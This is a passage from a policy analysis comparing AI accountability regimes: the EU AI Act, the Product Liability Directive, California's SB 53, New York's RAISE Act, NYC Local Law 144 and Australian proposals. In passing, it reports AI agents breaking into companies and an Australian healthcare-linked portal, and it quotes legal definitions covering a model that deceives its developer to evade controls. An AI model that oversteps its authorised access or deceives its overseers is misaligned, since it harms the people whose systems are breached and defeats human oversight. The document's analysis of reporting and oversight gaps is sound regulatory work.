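The AI Office can also inspect these companies' premises in the EU, question staff, appoint independent auditors and order a company to keep documents. A company that resists may have to pay up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. The Office can act on a complaint, and it must publish its decisions against companies. On paper, this is a forum in Bovens's full sense. But the Office doesn't have to appoint auditors, so a lot depends on its staff and budget. And if the software company had built the airline's hiring tool on someone else's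 model, national regulators, rather than the Office, would supervise it.

Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to evaluate them for serious risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office. Many leading developers have also signed a voluntary code that commits them to using independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions.

Article 99 of the EU AI Act caps fines for breaching most duties on high-risk systems at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. That cap doesn't cover failure to report an incident under Article 73, so each EU country sets its own penalty for that. The AI Office can apply the cap to any breach by a company it supervises.

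The Act requires the airline to tell Marta that it is using a high-risk system to help decide on her application. She can complain to a regulator, and if the decision significantly affects her, she can ask the airline to explain the tool's role in it. But the Act doesn't entitle her to compensation, so she would need to sue for it under another law, such as anti-discrimination law.

### When the duties start

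Most of this is still in the future. The rules on high-risk systems were due to start applying in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed them:

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Logging, conformity assessment and related duties for listed uses such as hiring and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | The same duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

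The postponement doesn't mention Articles 72 and 73, so their duties to monitor systems and report incidents have technically applied since 2 August 2026. But these duties cover only high-risk systems, and the rules that define "high-risk" are among those postponed. The articles therefore probably have little practical effect until December 2027.

Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption also covers new copies of those systems, so a company that first sold its hiring tool in November 2027 could keep selling it for years without the required logs, as long as it made no significant design changes. Most AI products change too often to stay exempt for that long, but the exemption still gives developers a reason to launch early and to describe each update as minor.

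### How missing evidence can count against a manufacturer

Another European law, the new Product Liability Directive (Directive (EU) 2024/2853), gives companies a financial reason to keep logs. It makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products even if they weren't negligent, and it explicitly treats software as a product. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date.

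The policy institute interface expects such liability laws to apply to AI agents, but warns that it can be hard to establish who should answer for harm that nobody intended or reasonably foresaw. The Directive also covers only death, injury, damage to property, and the destruction of data that the owner doesn't use for work. Marta therefore couldn't use it to claim for her cancelled ticket, which is a purely financial loss, or for discrimination by a hiring tool.

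Suppose instead that she buys a household robot, which knocks her over and breaks her wrist. The log of what the robot detected is on the manufacturer's server. Her case would go like this:

1. Marta sues and presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, such as her medical records and a photo of the robot at the foot of the stairs.
2. At her request, the court orders the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it has. The court limits the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. It can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in a form that people can understand.
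3. If the manufacturer doesn't disclose the log, the court must presume that the robot was defective.
4. Marta still has to prove her injury and show that the defect caused it. The court presumes the causal link if her injury is of a kind that such a defect typically causes.
5. The manufacturer can rebut either presumption, but the log it withheld may be the best evidence for doing so.

The tribunal in the Air Canada case chose to draw a similar inference from missing evidence, but the Directive makes step 3 mandatory for the court.

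Even with a presumption, a manufacturer can still have a reason to hide a log. Suppose Marta's claim is worth €50,000, and without the log she would win 40% of the time with no presumption and 80% of the time with one. The presumption raises the manufacturer's expected loss from withholding the log from €20,000 to €40,000. But if the log shows that the robot detected her and kept moving, she might win 95% of the time with it, so disclosing it would bring an expected loss of €47,500. To deter manufacturers from hiding the most damaging evidence, courts also need the power to punish concealment.

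If the manufacturer never made a log, it has none to disclose. Marta could then turn to other presumptions in the Directive. A court must presume a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm she suffered, and the Directive's introduction gives the example of a product that can't keep a log the law requires. The court must also presume a defect if technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove and Marta shows that a defect is likely. The first presumption covers a missing log only if another law requires the log. For many AI systems that law would be Article 12, so its postponement also weakens the Directive.

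### California and New York

California and New York have passed laws aimed at the largest AI developers. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The amended version of New York's RAISE Act became law in March 2026 and takes effect in January 2027, according to LegiPlex (2026). Both laws cover "frontier" models, which take more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and put the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks.

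| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Outside audit required? | No | No |
| Can a victim sue under the law? | No | No |

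The law firm analysis *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* draws attention to the difference in reporting deadlines. But the definition of an incident matters more than the deadline, and it is narrow. In the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the amended text, a critical safety incident means one of the following:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and this leads to death or injury;
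- a catastrophic risk comes about, meaning that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage;
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The break-ins by Claude and the attack on Hugging Face probably wouldn't qualify under the first three items, because nobody was physically hurt and the known damage was far below $1 billion. They would count only if a model had deceived its developer in the way the last item describes. A developer could therefore find that its model had broken into several companies and have no duty under the RAISE Act to report it. Aviation's reporting systems, by contrast, also cover near misses, which is largely why they are valuable.

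Neither law requires independent measurement. A developer must describe how it uses outside evaluators and disclose how far they were involved in assessing a new model, but it could comply by disclosing that they weren't involved. Illinois will go further by requiring audits starting in 2028.

The RAISE Act lets the state fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework or for making materially false statements about it. This makes voluntary promises enforceable in court, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which is where several of the 2026 incidents began. If a developer redacts a published document, it must describe and justify the redaction and keep the full version for five years so investigators can compare the two.

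The penalties are small. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for the largest developers. According to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, the original RAISE bill allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, and required annual safety reviews.

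The public can't yet judge how well California's reporting system works, because the state's first anonymised summary of incidents isn't due until January 2027. New York's is due a year later. New York also exempts the individual reports from its public-records law, so outsiders may never learn which company had which incident.

The federal government could still weaken both laws. IAPP describes a White House executive order meant to limit state AI laws through lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. That would take a court ruling or an act of Congress. The RAISE Act already allows New York to let developers follow an equivalent federal standard for incident reporting instead of the state's own, as long as they send the state copies of their reports.

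### New York City's audit law

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. An employer that uses such a tool to score job applicants must have had an independent auditor test it within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants who live in the city.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and for racial and ethnic groups:

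impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

If the airline's tool advanced 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women would be 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so the airline could publish 0.75, or even 0.25, and keep using the tool, though a very low ratio might help applicants sue under discrimination law. The auditor can't have helped build the tool or have a financial interest in the employer or the tool's vendor, but the employer still chooses and pays her.

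Few employers appear to have published the audit reports and notices that New York City's Local Law 144 requires for some hiring tools. Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers, much as job applicants would, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law. It covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider therefore can't tell whether an employer that publishes nothing is exempt or in breach.

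The city agency responsible for the law was missing possible breaches too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the agency's work. It found 17 possible breaches among 32 companies, while the agency had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the agency handled complaints. A summary from the Comptroller's office, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), adds that the agency had particular trouble when employers didn't disclose their use of AI, and that applicants often didn't know a tool had screened them.

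Relying on complaints can't work well here, because the people with a reason to complain don't know they have one. The fines don't make up for this weak detection. A first violation costs at most $500, so if the city catches about one violation in 17, the expected fine is at most about $29, which is less than any audit costs. Later violations can cost up to $1,500, and each day of use counts as a separate violation, so total fines could be much larger. The law might deter violations if the city looked for them itself and fined employers for every day of use.

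Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency has committed to adopting most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It would help to require employers to declare when a tool falls outside the law and give their reasons. The city would then have a list of declarations to check, and an employer that said nothing about its tool would be in violation for that alone.

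### Australia's proposals

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a web portal linked to Australia's healthcare system, but the breach didn't become public until September. A parliamentary committee then advised the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report on safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the inquiry that the company would support compulsory reporting of similar incidents.

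The committee's final report, published on 24 November, makes more than 40 recommendations (Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*). According to Neely's (2026) *An agent's account of what it did is not a record*, Recommendation 22 calls for laws that can hold people and companies accountable when agents carry out tasks they would otherwise be responsible for. Under this principle, Marta's airline couldn't blame its agent. But the principle doesn't settle the harder problem of how to divide responsibility between the airline and the developer.

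Neely concludes that companies will need better evidence than a chat log and the agent's own explanation. He describes a demonstration by the software company ServiceNow in which an agent was allowed to give refunds of less than $25. A control outside the model let an $18 refund through and stopped one for $40. The record of such a control shows what the company had authorised. The airline's log of Marta's cancellation lacked that information.

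These proposals aren't law yet. On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a separate review by the prime minister's department. The review recommended that officials consider deadlines for reporting incidents, but its recommendations don't create a duty to report them (EconoTimes, *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*, 2026).

### The case against heavier duties

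EU lawmakers said they postponed their own rules because technical standards and many of the national enforcement authorities were late, which made compliance more expensive than expected. This is a good reason to delay detailed requirements, since a developer can't be sure its logs are good enough until someone has defined what that means. But it is a poor reason to delay simple requirements, because a company doesn't need a technical standard to keep the logs it already has after a serious incident, or to tell a regulator that the incident happened.

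A stronger objection to compulsory audits is that methods for testing AI systems are still immature. If experts don't agree on how to test a system, a law may force companies to buy a test that means little and let them advertise the result. Local Law 144 shows the risk, because an impact ratio is easy to calculate but doesn't show whether the tool chooses good employees. But, as with Surat's pollution monitors, waiting for perfect measurements could mean waiting forever. Lawmakers could start with failures that are easy to define, such as cancelling the wrong person's ticket, and leave out questions experts still disagree on.

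Smaller firms also complain that large companies can spread the cost of lawyers and auditors over far more customers. The European Union has responded with simpler paperwork and lower maximum fines. Fines for small and medium-sized firms were already capped at the lower of €15 million and 3% of turnover, and the Digital Omnibus extends this cap to somewhat larger companies. One with a turnover of €100 million now faces a maximum fine of €3 million, down from €15 million.

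A small firm's hiring tool can reject as many applicants as a large firm's, so the number of people a system affects would be a better basis for legal duties than the developer's size. Light duties for developers can also hurt small firms that only use AI. In Britain, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that powerful developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, which often have fewer resources and are less able to prevent harm.

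Another parliamentary report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), argues that safety rules help growth because AI won't spread through the economy if people don't trust it. The argument is plausible but easy to overstate, since people often use products they distrust. The committee's list of gaps in British law is more useful, and includes independent verification of safety claims, compulsory incident reporting, and redress.

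Heavy duties would also be wasteful for most uses of AI. Neely thinks a chat log is enough for an agent that summarises documents or books meetings, and that detailed records should start when it spends money, makes commitments for the business or advises customers. The EU instead lists sensitive fields such as hiring and credit. That list leaves out an agent that can cancel any passenger's ticket, though a rule based on the agent's powers would have covered Marta.

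The main laws compare as follows:

| Law | Record | Independent measurement | Track record | Consequence | Route for the affected person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months | Rare; most developers assess themselves | Developer's own monitoring, unpublished | Fines up to €15 million or 3% of turnover; recall | Complaint and explanation, no compensation |
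| EU Product Liability Directive | No logging duty, but withheld evidence leads to a presumption of defect | None | None | Compensation | Lawsuit over injury, property or personal data |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Published risk framework, incident reports | Disclosure of any outside evaluation | None | Fines up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York | Can report an incident but not sue under these laws |
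| Local Law 144 | Published audit summary | Yearly audit by an auditor the employer chooses | Selection rates by group, with no pass mark | Fines up to $1,500 per violation | Notice and complaint |
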